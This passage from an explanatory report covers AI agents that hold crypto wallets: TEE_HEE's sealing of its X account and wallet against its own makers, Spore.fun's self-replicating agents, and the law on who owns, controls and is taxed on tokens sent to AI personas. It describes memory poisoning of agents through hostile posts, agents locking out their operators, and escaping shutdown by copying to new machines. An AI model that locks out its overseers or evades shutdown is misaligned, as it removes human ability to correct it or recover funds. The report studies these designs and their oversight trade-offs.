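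Inside the TEE, the program picks a random number as the private key, computes the matching address and publishes only the address. The processor encrypts the memory that holds the key, so an administrator who copies that memory cannot read it. To make a payment, the program signs the instruction inside the TEE and sends out only the signed result.

The hardware keeps the key from the operator only if the program also keeps it secret. It would not stop a program from emailing its key to the developers, so outsiders need to know which program is running. They can check through remote attestation. When the machine loads the software, the processor computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters any part of the software. It then uses a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer to sign a report containing the hash. Outsiders can check the signature, build the published source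 code, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the report. If the hashes match, the machine started with the published program.

The program can also add its own data to the report. Including a wallet address, for example, links that address to the code. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cautions that the strength of the evidence depends on the kind of TEE and on how much one trusts the manufacturer's signing system.

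### Sealing an X account

Keeping the makers out of an X account is harder than keeping them out of a wallet, because they started with the account's login details and X lets people reset a lost password. To deal with this, TEE_HEE's program used a web browser inside the TEE to log in to an email account at Cock.li, a service that allows accounts with no recovery option. It confirmed that this account had none and changed the password to one it had just generated.

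The program then changed the X password in the same way and set the sealed email account as the address for password resets. It removed any phone number, disconnected other apps and ended all open sessions, since any of these could have let the makers back in. It then obtained a credential that lets software post without the password and began posting every 30 minutes.

The attestation report came immediately after the password change and included the account's username. The published code could reach that step only after locking the makers out, so a valid report with the username was good evidence that they no longer had access.

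### What attestation left unproved

A valid report shows that a particular program has exclusive control of a key or an account. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) says that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", so somebody still has to read the code, and others have to be able to rebuild it exactly. Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, a guide to checking TEE_HEE's report, acknowledges that outsiders could not yet fully rebuild the operating system underneath the program. The team also could not publish the file that launched the program, because it contained passwords for outside services. Instead, they offered a zero-knowledge proof, which confirmed that the file named the right program without revealing the file itself. The proof did not show what the file's other settings were.

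TEE_HEE's text was generated outside the TEE. The program sent each request to a language model through OpenRouter, a commercial service, and Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to handle the requests faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter could in principle have substituted their own text without changing the attestation report. This was still an improvement over an arrangement where TEE_HEE's makers could do the same, because OpenRouter had no obvious interest in what TEE_HEE posted.

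Phala also overstated the agent's security when it claimed that even hackers with physical access to the machine could not tamper with the agent. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes a TEE in a guarded data centre from one in a laboratory, where an attacker can probe the chip for traces of its secrets. The programme for *TEE.salon @ Buenos Aires 6th Edition (11/18/2025)* (2025), a meeting of TEE developers, included registries of trusted machines as protection against physical attacks and named Phala among the contributors.

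TEE_HEE's program controlled its wallet, but attestation does not affect who legally owns the assets in it. Nous Research writes of the agent's "exclusive ownership" and argues that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". By that definition, a thief would own any stolen goods he could stop others from taking back.

### TEE_HEE's week and the TEE token

TEE_HEE went live on the afternoon of 29 October 2024, California time, and gave its wallet address in its first post. Phala's timeline shows that, 89 minutes after the launch, someone created a memecoin called TEE. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) reports that the token's market capitalisation approached $50 million within six hours and had fallen to $20 million by the time of the article.

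ChainCatcher also cites an X user who looked up the first address to send TEE_HEE money and found that it had bought TEE very early and kept most of its holding. Traders who follow successful wallets noticed and started buying. The sender may just have liked the experiment, but the transfer also worked as an advertisement, much like the tokens that promoters sent to Truth Terminal, and sealing the wallet did not prevent this.

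The makers said they had no connection with any token, and Phala argued that the attestation data proved there was no link. The data could show that TEE_HEE's program had not created the token and did not control it, but not whether any of the people who built the agent had bought some, because their personal wallets were outside the TEE. Buyers had to rely on the makers' statement for that, as GOAT's buyers had to rely on Ayrey's.

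The makers were due to regain access seven days after launch, when the program would print the account's credentials to a log that the administrators could read. They could then recover the account or pass it to another AI system. The project's README, the introductory file to its code, which Ecosyste.ms copied on 7 November, lists irreversible transfer of control as a core requirement and the seven-day recovery period as a security feature, but the two are hard to reconcile. The makers could also unplug the single machine at any time.

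The credentials should have appeared on 5 November. Neither the README nor Nous Research's post records whether the makers took the account back, or how much ether the wallet received. Nous Research says the timed release covers account credentials, but that the wallet's private key never leaves the TEE. If that is true and the program had no sealed backup, switching off the machine destroyed the key, and any ether still at the address will stay there permanently.

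### How Spore.fun was supposed to work

Spore.fun opened on 25 December 2024. Marvin Tong and the Phala team described it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". The best account of it is *Spore in the Wild* by Hu and Rong (2025), who followed the project for four months, analysed its blockchain records and interviewed two of its developers.

Each agent was a language model that ran in Phala's TEEs and had a store of past interactions, an X account and a wallet. It first launched a token on Pump.fun and began promoting it. The agent paid for its computing out of its own funds. If the token's market capitalisation reached $500,000, the agent could launch child agents with slightly altered settings. If the token did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the software shut the agent down and sent any remaining money to a common treasury.

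People traded the tokens whose prices determined which agents survived, despite the project's slogan that only AI may create AI. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) adds that a parent's token holders voted on its children's characteristics. The $500,000 was a paper value that buyers could reach by spending far less, and the agent's treasury did not necessarily receive any of their money.

### Thirteen descendants and one survivor

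Hu and Rong count two children in the second generation, named Adam and Eve, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. With the original agent, that makes 14. On 18 May 2025 only the original was still running. Its token had a market capitalisation of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.45.

That balance is the clearest figure for what any of the agents accumulated. Hu and Rong do not break it down by asset type, so part of its value may have been unrealized. They also do not report the 13 descendants' earnings or how much money the dead agents left to the common treasury. It is therefore uncertain whether the survivor's income covered its computing costs.

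Much of the trouble came from snipers, which are traders and bots that buy a new token as soon as it launches to resell it at a higher price. Snipers could watch a parent's wallet on the public ledger and see when the parent was preparing to fund a child. Hu and Rong write that this "wiped out" Generation 1. The original agent survived, so by Generation 1 they probably mean the first attempts to launch children.

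The developers responded with a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches and kept the one with the fewest snipers. Ordinary buyers complained that they could end up with one of the six rejected tokens. A later version started launches at random times, abandoned any with suspicious early buying and announced the address only when the pattern looked normal. Hu and Rong compare this contest to predators and prey evolving together. But humans wrote the defences, and the experiment might have ended within weeks without those defences.

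The agents were also vulnerable to memory poisoning, in which people feed an agent false or hostile text that its software stores and later returns to the model. Trolls got an agent to use an insult by repeating it many times. One developer described people flooding an agent's X feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. A TEE prevents outsiders from editing the stored text directly, but the program was designed to save what strangers wrote.

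Adam and Eve had the same code but about two weeks of different conversations. When a developer proposed letting the public contribute traits to their children, Adam posted that it wanted no human involvement and Eve welcomed the idea. Tong chose to turn the posts into policy. Adam's line would launch tokens with no protection against snipers, and Eve's would accept public proposals and set aside fixed shares of its treasury. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to each agent's stored conversations and to chance, not to any conscious decision.

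*Conversable Complexity* (2026) considers Spore.fun important because markets and online attention, not a benchmark set by researchers, determined which agents lasted. The results suggest that these pressures mostly selected for hype. Adam's and Eve's tokens drew large sums almost as soon as they launched, before either agent had done much, and the lines died out when the memecoin market cooled. Hu and Rong agree that five generations did not produce the continuing novelty they were looking for.

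### Who could still stop the agents

Spore.fun's developers could not read an agent's private key, but they could change its software and shut it down. One developer said that the server automatically stops running an agent whose market capitalisation has fallen for two weeks. Hu and Rong report that the developers had a kill switch that let them end any agent at will.

X also had power over the agents through its account rules. It limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, but this barely constrained the original agent, which made 17,214 posts between January and April 2025, or about 143 a day. The identity rules matter more. X requires accounts that post through its developer tools to keep a verified phone number on file, but TEE_HEE's program had deleted phone numbers because they can be used to take an account back. An agent may therefore be unable to follow X's rules while locking out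 its operator.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stage at which an agent can pay its own bills but still depends on one host, so shutting down the host disables the agent no matter how much money it has. To get past that stage, an agent would have to copy itself to new machines faster than anyone could take the copies down. Spore.fun's agents did not do this. Their children were new agents with separate tokens, and a parent's death was final even if it had children.

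### Why builders give up the keys

For *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 people who build or study such agents and analysed ten recorded talks. The main motive they found was distrust of other people. One developer said buyers trust these agents because the agents hold the keys, so no human can dump the tokens. Another asked how anyone could safely deposit money with an agent whose operator might have a back door. Some also liked the idea of an agent that would carry out a group's policy after the founders had left, without someone having to sign transactions in the middle of the night.

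The study is good evidence of what builders hope for, but not of how widely others share their view. The researchers recruited known developers and people those developers recommended, and most of the talks came from a single Ethereum conference.

An agent with its own key can still dump all its tokens if its code permits, and a language model may be easier to talk into a sale than a careful human. A program with no function for selling would protect buyers, but a simple time lock on the tokens would do the same without any AI. Buyers also might not check who controls the wallet. Hu and colleagues, who are specialists, describe Truth Terminal as independently managing its own wallet, although Ayrey had said publicly that he managed it, so many traders will probably make the same mistake.

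### The power to steal and the power to correct

Hu and colleagues identify a dilemma in these designs. Language models make mistakes and strangers can manipulate them, which is a reason to let a human step in. But a human who can step in may also be able to take the money, which the TEE was meant to prevent. One interviewee compared giving such agents power to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database".

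When an overlong tool name froze the agent Lobstar Wilde in February 2026, Pash had to start a new session by hand. If the same software had been running in a TEE that he could not enter, the agent would have stayed frozen, with his $50,000 and all the strangers' tokens inside. A restart might not have helped if the software had reloaded the faulty message.

Sealed agents are often easier to stop than Hu and colleagues suggest by calling them unstoppable. One of their interviewees said most agents collapse once someone cuts off their data feeds or access to outside services. Recovering the money is harder. If the key exists only inside the program, shutting the program down prevents further losses but may strand the remaining money. Spore.fun's rule of sending a failed agent's money to a common treasury was a sensible precaution, provided the agent could still make the payment.

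The dilemma is less severe if designers separate the power to freeze payments from the power to change the code. A person who can only freeze payments cannot redirect them, although they could refuse to release the money until their demands were met. Several interviewees favoured something like this, either human "counselors" who could veto risky actions or a group whose members would have to sign jointly to halt an agent. The power to freeze payments would have been enough to stop the theft from Grok's wallet if someone had been watching.

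Changing the code is more dangerous, because whoever can install a new version can install one that pays them. A Spore.fun developer described a system in which a single keyholder, a group of keyholders or a vote on the blockchain decides on updates. Attestation helps because any new version has a different hash, so outsiders can see that the code has changed. The system would also need a waiting period so that they could see the change before the new version could spend anything. That would delay urgent repairs, such as the patches against snipers.

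Builders also have their own reasons to keep some access. One told Hu and colleagues that his team felt legally responsible for an agent because they kept it running, even though someone else had launched its coin. Qu and colleagues expect the first self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developers or pay them part of any surplus, because developers gain little from an agent that keeps everything it earns.

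## Who owns the assets under existing law

Under existing law, a program can control tokens without owning them, although Nous Research wrote that TEE_HEE had exclusive ownership of its wallet. Tokens can be property, but only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that the law allows to own things, can own property. Present AI systems are not legal persons. The tokens that strangers send to an AI persona therefore either still belong to the sender or now belong to another human or organisation, perhaps the operator.

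Courts and legislatures have largely settled the first three steps. No court has decided who owns tokens sent to an AI persona, so the last step depends on older cases about gifts to relatives, pets and disaster funds.

### Tokens as property

Andy Ayrey lives in New Zealand, where the main authority is the High Court's decision in *Ruscoe v Cryptopia Ltd (in liquidation)* (2020). Cryptopia was an exchange that let customers trade about 900 kinds of token and held the tokens for them. Hackers took about NZ$30 million of tokens in January 2019, and the company went into liquidation four months later with about NZ$170 million left. More than 800,000 customers had a claim to the remaining tokens. Cryptopia's other creditors wanted the liquidators to share the tokens among everyone the company owed.

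Justice Gendall applied a test from a 1965 English case, which requires property to be definable, identifiable by third parties, transferable to them, and reasonably permanent. Tokens are definable because the ledger assigns each balance to one public key. Third parties can identify an owner because the private key lets its holder exclude everyone else, which the judge considered a better sign of ownership than the ability to use a thing. Tokens are transferable because people trade them, and reasonably permanent because the ledger keeps them in existence until the holder spends them. He also rejected the argument that tokens are only information, which nobody can own, because nobody can spend the same token twice, whereas anyone can copy information without limit.

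The judgment describes each transfer as generating a new private key, but on Solana and Ethereum one key can authorise any number of transfers. The error barely affects the reasoning, because the shared ledger prevents double spending whether or not the key changes.

The ruling covers even tokens that hardly anyone wants. Cryptopia had stopped trading in about 400 of its tokens, yet the judge found that all of them were property. He compared an asset with no market price to polluted land, which still belongs to somebody even if it costs too much to clean up. A worthless memecoin in a persona's wallet therefore also has an owner.

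English judges traditionally sorted personal property into things a person can possess, such as a car, and rights a person can enforce by suing, such as a debt. A memecoin is neither, which made it difficult to classify. The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* provides that a digital thing can still be the object of property rights even if it fits neither category. The Act applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and became law on 2 December 2025, according to the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*. Courts still have to decide which digital things are property and who owns them.

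### Why an AI system cannot hold title

In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations. These commonly include the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. AI systems have no legal personality. The law can extend it to new holders, as it has to temples in India and a river in New Zealand, but this takes a decision by a legislature or a court. An AI system does not gain legal personality by generating a private key. The position in the United States is the same. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, writes that AI "can manage assets but cannot own them".

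Courts have considered the legal status of AI systems in cases brought by Stephen Thaler, who names his systems as inventors and authors. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled that his system DABUS was not a person and so could not be an inventor. A US appeals court reached a similar result on copyright. According to Skadden's *Appellate Court Affirms Human Authorship Requirement for Copyrighting AI-Generated Works* (2025), it did so partly because the copyright statute assumes an author can hold property, which a machine cannot. New Zealand's High Court also ruled against DABUS in 2023, and the broadcaster RNZ reported that Thaler was to appeal on 24 February 2026.

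These cases interpret patent and copyright statutes, so they are not rulings on tokens. But they cast doubt on an argument an operator might make, that whoever owns the bot owns whatever it acquires. Thaler made a similar argument based on accession, the rule that the owner of a tree also owns its fruit, and the UK Supreme Court refused to apply it to inventions. Gowling WLG's *Patent applications must identify human inventors* reports that the Court of Appeal had already found no general rule giving a machine's owner the intangible property the machine creates. In the US case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit did not consider whether Thaler was himself the author, because he had waived that argument.

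Tokens sent by strangers differ from inventions because the AI system did not make them. An operator could more plausibly argue that the senders gave the tokens to him.

### Holding the key and holding title

Holding a private key is good evidence of ownership, just as wearing a watch is, but other evidence can outweigh it. At Cryptopia, only the company held the private keys, but Justice Gendall ruled that it held the tokens on trust for its customers. In a trust, a trustee holds the legal title to property but must use it for someone else, called the beneficiary. Because the customers were the beneficiaries, the company's creditors could not take the tokens.

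American law makes the distinction in Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt one by one. Article 12 deals with digital assets under the name "controllable electronic records". It took effect in New York on 3 June 2026 and covers Bitcoin, Ether and various other digital assets, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Emerging Technologies Amendments to the New York Uniform Commercial Code* (2026). Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* (2026) reports that more than 30 other jurisdictions have adopted the same amendments in some form.

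Under the statute's definition in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026), a person controls a token if they can enjoy substantially all its benefit, stop others from doing so, and transfer those powers. They must also be able to show that they have these powers, for instance with a cryptographic key. Several people can share control, so the definition can cover a multisig wallet like the one Ayrey set up for Truth Terminal.

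Control of a token does not determine who owns it. Under the New York State Senate's *Rights in Controllable Account, Controllable Electronic Record, and Controllable Payment Intangible* (2025), other law determines whether a person acquires a right in a token, and what right. Shadid (2025), in *Corporate and Commercial FLASHPOINTS June 2025*, gives the example of a hacker who steals bitcoin and has control of it, although the victim still owns it.

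The victim can lose the bitcoin, however, if the hacker sells it. A buyer who gives value, acts in good faith, has no notice of anyone else's claim and obtains control takes the bitcoin free of the victim's claim. Shadid reports that critics find the drafting faulty. They argue that a thief has no interest to transfer, so someone who buys from the thief is not a "purchaser". The drafters clearly meant to protect that buyer, because traders cannot check the history of every token they buy.

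Someone who receives stolen assets as a gift lacks the protection that a good-faith buyer may have, because they paid nothing. If a promoter sends stolen tokens to an AI persona's wallet, the original owner can still claim them from the operator. A trader who later buys the tokens from the operator in good faith may be able to keep them.

Only a person can have control under Article 12. The definition of "person" on the New York State Senate website lists individuals, companies, trusts, governments and "any other legal or commercial entity". Everything else on the list is a human being or a body through which human beings act, which counts against the argument that a trading bot is a commercial entity. So nobody has control of tokens in a sealed wallet like TEE_HEE's while only the program can use the key, though somebody may still own them.

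### Gifts to a recipient that cannot own

To make a gift, the giver must intend to give the property away and must deliver it, and the recipient must accept it. The public ledger usually proves delivery. Intention is also usually clear, since people who send tokens to a famous chatbot rarely expect them back. In property law, a promoter's transfer can still be a gift if the motive is selfish. A company that hands out free samples wants customers, but it also intends the people who take the samples to own them.

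Courts presume that a recipient accepts a gift until he refuses it. In *Standing v Bowring*, an English case of 1885, a woman put £6,000 of government stock into the joint names of herself and her godson without telling him, and later wanted it back. The court ruled against her because title had passed before the godson knew about the gift, and only he could reject it. On this reasoning, an operator can become the owner of unsolicited tokens before learning of them. He can disclaim them when he finds out, but once he sells them or uses them as his own, he has accepted them.

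Ownership is harder to determine when a sender says the tokens are for the bot. In *Estate of Russell* (1968), a California woman had left everything to her friend Chester Quinn and her dog, Roxy Russell. Quinn argued that she had meant him to have everything and look after the dog. The California Supreme Court ruled that the dog could not inherit, and that its half went to the woman's niece, who was her legal heir.

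A court could avoid this result for an AI persona by treating the bot's name as a label for the person behind it, as it would with a cheque made out to a shop's trading name. This is plausible if the sender knew that a human ran the wallet, but less so if the sender believed the bot was independent, as many of Truth Terminal's followers did.

If a gift fails, the usual result is a resulting trust, under which the recipient holds the property for the person who sent it. English judges have disagreed about what happens when donors are anonymous. After a bus killed a group of marine cadets at Gillingham in 1951, the public gave more than the memorial fund could use. A judge decided in 1958 that the surplus belonged to the donors, including people who had dropped coins into collecting boxes and would never come forward. In a 1970 case about a police widows' fund, another judge thought it unrealistic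 that such people wanted their coins back. He ruled that they had given up the money completely, so it went to the Crown as ownerless property. People who send tokens from pseudonymous addresses resemble collecting-box donors, except that a sender who still has the private key can prove which transfer was theirs.

The remaining possibility is a trust for a purpose, such as paying for the bot's computing. English law and the systems derived from it generally reject private purpose trusts, because a trust needs a beneficiary who can take the trustee to court. Trusts for animals are an old exception. In *Re Dean* (1889), a judge upheld a gift of £750 a year to maintain a man's horses and hounds, although the animals could not enforce it in court. Every US state now has a law that permits trusts for pets. Typically the owner or a court names someone to enforce the trust, and a court can release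 money that the animal does not need. In 2008 a New York judge reduced the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog from $12 million to $2 million.

A chatbot resembles a pet in that it cannot own anything and costs money to keep running. But the pet statutes apply only to animals, and English judges have refused to add to the old exceptions. A vet can estimate how much money a dog will need, but a chatbot's needs are harder to estimate because it may run for any length of time on any amount of hardware. Most senders also gave no instructions, and a court cannot enforce an unstated purpose.

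### The tokens sent to Truth Terminal

There are four possible answers to who owns the tokens that strangers sent to Truth Terminal.

| Possible owner | Strongest argument for | Strongest argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Ayrey, outright | He controlled the address and was the only legal person there to accept a gift | Many senders meant the tokens for the bot, as he acknowledged by promising to use them for its needs |
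| Ayrey, as trustee for the bot's needs | This fits his promises and what many fans probably wanted | No beneficiary can enforce the trust, and the exception for animals does not cover software |
| The senders | A gift fails if the intended recipient cannot own property | They gave the tokens up for good, and the promoters got publicity in return |
| The foundation | Ayrey said it would hold the wallets | It could receive only the rights that Ayrey had to give |

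Ayrey probably became the owner of most of the tokens when they arrived in the wallet. His claim is strongest for tokens sent after he wrote publicly in October 2024 that he managed the wallet, because senders could then have known that a human would receive them. His claim is weakest for the half share of SCOOP, because the person who launched SCOOP was following a story in which an AI character asked for the tokens.

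It is less certain whether Ayrey could keep the tokens for himself. In *Ruscoe*, the High Court of New Zealand accepted that people can create a trust through their conduct, without using the word. Ayrey kept the bot's tokens apart from his own and said he would leave them alone until a governance process was in place. But the court also discussed *Quoine v B2C2*, in which Singapore's appeal judges ruled that keeping customers' assets in separate wallets did not by itself create a trust. Ayrey was also promising to set up a legal entity, and courts do not normally treat a promise to create a trust as a trust. The beneficiaries in *Ruscoe* were Cryptopia's customers, people whose names or account numbers appeared in a database. Truth Terminal is not a legal person, so it could not be a beneficiary however clearly Ayrey expressed himself.

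If the Fartcoin that the wallet sold in January 2025 still belonged to the people who had sent it, they could claim the proceeds, including any GOAT bought with them. Such a claim is unlikely to succeed, because promoters would have to argue in court that they had not intended to give the tokens away, even though they had advertised the transfers as gifts.

### The balance in Grok's wallet

Most of the known income of Grok's wallet came from creator fees, which gift law fits poorly because the traders who paid them got the trades they paid for. Those traders have no reason to expect a refund.

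| Possible owner | Strongest argument for | Strongest argument against |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | The wallet was tied to an account that it ran, and its staff could probably have logged in | It did not ask for the wallet and is not known to have accepted anything in it |
| Bankr | Its system could make the wallet pay, and did | It set up the wallet for the account holder and disclaimed any custody |
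| domin, the user who asked for the token | Without the request there would have been no fees | The fees went to Grok's wallet from the start, and domin is not known to have objected |
| DRB's holders | They generated much of the trading and helped recover the stolen tokens | Their tokens carry no rights over the wallet |

xAI has the best claim, by default more than on merit. Under the rule in *Standing v Bowring*, it did not need to know about the money to own it, and its silence was not a refusal. A court would first have to extend that rule from gifts to automatic fees. If xAI disclaimed the balance, there would be no obvious giver to return it to, and a state might eventually take it as unclaimed property.

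The answer on control could be different under Article 12. Under New York's version, a person's power over a token is not exclusive if they need another party to act with them to use it and that party can act alone. xAI would have had to go through Bankr's system to spend anything, but Bankr's system signed the transfer of 4 May 2026 without anyone at xAI approving it. If Bankr could also have spent the tokens for its own benefit, Bankr alone may have had control while xAI had title. The result depends on technical details of the wallet that neither Bankr nor Privy, its wallet supplier, has made clear.

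The attacker gained control of three billion DRB but not title to them. People who bought the tokens from the attacker in good faith probably own them now. The money that came back replaces the stolen tokens, so it belongs to whoever owned them before the theft. The judge in *Ruscoe* took this approach to the Cryptopia hack. According to WTLR's *Ruscoe & anr v Cryptopia Ltd* (2021), anything the liquidators recovered was to go back to the trusts the hackers had taken it from. Bankr's offer to consult DRB's holders about the missing 20% was therefore a courtesy, unless xAI gave up its claim. The holders who helped with the recovery might ask for a reward, but their help did not make them owners of the recovered money.

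### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer

Nik Pash almost certainly owned the 52 million LOBSTAR tokens before his agent gave them away. He had set up the wallet, put his own money in it and left the agent running with strangers' tokens in the same wallet. The only other people with a serious claim at that point were the senders, who could argue, as Truth Terminal's senders could, that they meant the tokens for the agent. Their argument is weaker because Pash had not announced any separate plan for the bot.

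The man who asked for 4 SOL could say that he owned the tokens because Pash's agent had given them to him. Pash had told the agent to do whatever it wanted with the money and had set no limit that would have prevented the transfer. Hoppe explains that US law attributes an AI agent's actions to a person or company even when the agent behaves unpredictably. If the gift is attributed to Pash on that basis, the agent's carelessness in making it would be too.

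Pash's best reply is that carelessness does not prevent recovery. In *Kelly v Solari* (1841), an English insurer paid a widow on a policy after its directors forgot that it was invalid. The court ruled that a payer who has truly forgotten a fact can recover the money, however careless he was. American courts apply a similar rule to mistaken payments. Lobstar Wilde's error resembled the insurer's, because a restart had erased its working record of the earlier gift. Courts are also more willing to undo a gift than a sale, since the recipient gave nothing for it. In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), the UK Supreme Court said that a judge can cancel a gift if the mistake behind it was so serious that letting the gift stand would be unjust. Sending more than a hundred times the intended value would seem to meet that test.

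Pash would have difficulty claiming mistake because he was not thinking about the balance when the agent sent it, so he had no mistaken belief of his own. The nearest precedent is *Quoine*, in which a programming fault led a trader's software to sell ether for about 250 times its market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The Singapore courts ruled that the exchange had broken its contract. They assessed mistake by what the programmers knew, because the programs had no knowledge of their own. That approach suits software that follows fixed rules but works badly for a language model, which may send money for reasons its operator never considered. No court has decided whether a language model's error about a balance counts as its operator's mistake.

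If the story about the uncle with tetanus was false, Pash could also argue fraud. A person who obtains a gift by fraud gets title to it, but the giver can cancel that title. However, the lie accounts for only about $300 of what the agent gave, and the rest resulted from the agent's own error.

Traders who bought the tokens from the recipient have a strong position, because they paid for them. Pash could challenge those who knew that the agent had sent the tokens by accident, since the law does not protect buyers who have notice of a property claim. Reading a joke about the agent's foolishness probably does not count as notice that anyone wants the tokens back. If the recipient sold to an automated pool, the immediate buyer was a program, and a court would have to decide whether the people who had supplied the pool's money were the purchasers.

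In practice, Pash would have a claim for money against the recipient, who received about $40,000. The claim would be worth a little less than that. The recipient might say that he had already lost most of the money on another memecoin. Courts accept that kind of defence from people who spent a mistaken payment in good faith, but someone who asked for 4 SOL and received 5% of a token's supply would struggle to claim that he suspected nothing.

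### US tax on unsolicited tokens

The US Supreme Court said in 1955 that income includes any clear gain over which a taxpayer has complete dominion. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) applies this idea to tokens. Under Revenue Ruling 2019-24, people who receive new tokens after a blockchain splits in two have income once they have "dominion and control", meaning that they can sell, transfer or otherwise dispose of the tokens. The amount of income is the tokens' fair market value at that time. Under Revenue Ruling 2023-14, the same rule applies to tokens that people earn by helping to run a blockchain. Neither ruling deals with tokens that a promoter sends to a stranger, but the reasoning applies easily to them.

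Recipients do not owe income tax on gifts, but tax law defines gifts more narrowly than property law does. In *Commissioner v. Duberstein* (1960), a businessman had given another company the names of possible customers and received a Cadillac in thanks. The Supreme Court said that a gift must come from "detached and disinterested generosity", and that the giver's intention matters most. It let stand a finding that the car was payment for past help or an inducement to help again.

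A fan who sends tokens because a chatbot made her laugh may be making a gift under this test. A promoter who sends 5% of a new token in the hope of an endorsement probably is not, even if he calls the transfer a gift and the operator becomes the owner. One wallet may therefore hold both tokens that were taxable when received and tokens that were not, and the ledger does not distinguish them. Creator fees are easier to classify because traders do not pay them out of generosity.

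Failing the test mainly makes the tax due sooner. The recipient of a true gift takes over the giver's original cost and pays tax on any gain when he sells. If the giver created the memecoin, that cost may be close to zero, so nearly the whole sale price is taxable. But a recipient who owes tax when the tokens arrive, before selling anything, may not have the money to pay it. The 50 million tokens in the earlier pool example are worth $500,000 on paper but would sell for about $83,300. At the top federal rate of 37%, tax on the paper value would be $185,000, more than twice what the tokens would sell for. Selling at once would produce a large capital loss, but an individual can deduct such losses only against capital gains and up to $3,000 a year of other income. The owner would have a good argument that the fair market value of such a large block was what it would actually have sold for,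 which would cut the tax to about $31,000.

It is uncertain whether an operator who ignores unsolicited tokens has income. The closest case is *Haverly v. United States* (1975), in which publishers had sent unsolicited sample textbooks to a Chicago school principal. He gave them to the school library and claimed a $400 charitable deduction. The appeals court ruled that the books were income because he had treated them as his own by claiming the deduction. It did not say that every unwanted sample is taxable on delivery. As written, the 2019 IRS ruling is stricter, because tokens count as income if the holder could sell them, whether or not he chose to.

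On either approach, the tax falls on a person or an organisation. A bot is not a separate taxpayer, even if its operator says that it owns the tokens, although a real trust or foundation might be. Ayrey reportedly faced this problem, but he lives in New Zealand, so US rules would not normally determine what he owes. xAI could argue that it never had dominion over Grok's wallet because Bankr was an intermediary between it and the money. That argument is weaker if an xAI employee could have logged in and withdrawn the ether at any time.

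Pash may be in the worst position, assuming he pays US tax. The strangers who sent his agent 5% of LOBSTAR stood to gain if it promoted the token, so their transfer probably fails the *Duberstein* test for a gift. He could owe income tax on the tokens' value when they arrived. The agent then gave them away to an individual for nothing in return, and a gift to an individual is not deductible.

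## Proposals to let an AI own property, and laws against it

Andy Ayrey wants Truth Terminal to become a sovereign, independent entity, but existing law does not let an AI system own property. Changing that would require a legal workaround or a new statute. Scholars have proposed both since 1992, while several US states have passed laws against AI personhood. The main proposals differ in who would own the assets, who would control them, who would pay for harm and how anyone could intervene.

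| Design | Who holds title | Who decides | Who pays for harm | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation run by humans | The foundation | Its board, guided by the AI's stated aims | The foundation | The board or a court steps in |
| AI as trustee | The AI, for human beneficiaries | The AI, within the trust's terms | An insurer | A court replaces the trustee |
| Company with no members | The company | A program | The company | A court dissolves the company |
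| A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run | The company | AI managers | The company, and sometimes its owners | The owners close it or a court seizes its assets |
| Limited legal status | The AI | The AI | The AI's funds or insurance, and people who enabled or profited from it | A court freezes the funds |
| Property and contract rights | The AI | The AI | The AI | A court rules against it |

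### Humans who act for an AI

Existing law lets a foundation hold assets for an AI. A foundation is a legal person, so it can own tokens, sign contracts and owe tax, and its founding documents can direct the board to spend money on purposes stated in the AI's output. That output has no legal force by itself. The founder has to decide in advance which output counts, because retraining can change the purposes a model generates, as apparently happened with Truth Terminal.

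A trust could serve a similar purpose in much of the United States. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, allows certain trusts that have a noncharitable purpose and no beneficiary. Such a trust can last up to 21 years, and its creator can name someone to enforce it. Most purpose trusts fail in English law because no one can enforce them. Paying for a particular chatbot's computing might qualify as a purpose, although no court appears to have considered it. A court could also release money from the trust if it exceeded what the purpose required, so a trust with $40 million and a modest computing bill might lose most of its funds.

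Xu objects that an AI operating through a shell company or a trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. For anyone worried about prompt injection, that dependence is the design's main advantage, because a director can refuse a foolish payment. Courts also have a person to give orders to. But directors can neglect the AI's purposes or overpay themselves, and the AI cannot sue them.

In 1992 the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could be a trustee. In his thought experiment, a human trustee at first takes investment advice from a program. The program gradually does more of the work, until the human has little to do except in unusual cases. Finally, someone setting up a new trust leaves the human out, to save the fee and remove the risk of embezzlement. The AI then holds legal title and must use the property for the beneficiaries.

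Solum considered two main objections to an AI trustee. A trustee who mismanages a trust has to compensate the beneficiaries, and an AI has no money of its own, so he suggested insurance. Given what happened with Lobstar Wilde, that insurance would probably have been expensive in 2026. A trustee also needs judgement when circumstances change unexpectedly, so he suggested limiting AIs to simple trusts or handing difficult decisions to a human. Solum's AI is an owner only in form, because all the benefit goes to people. Fans who want Truth Terminal's tokens to serve Truth Terminal need a way for an AI to be the beneficiary.

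### Companies with no one behind them

Shawn Bayern, also an American law professor, argued in 2014 that company law already allows software to run a legal person with no human behind it. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Someone creates an LLC as its only member, adopts an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns, leaving the company with no members. The company can own tokens and make contracts, and the program controls it without being a legal person.

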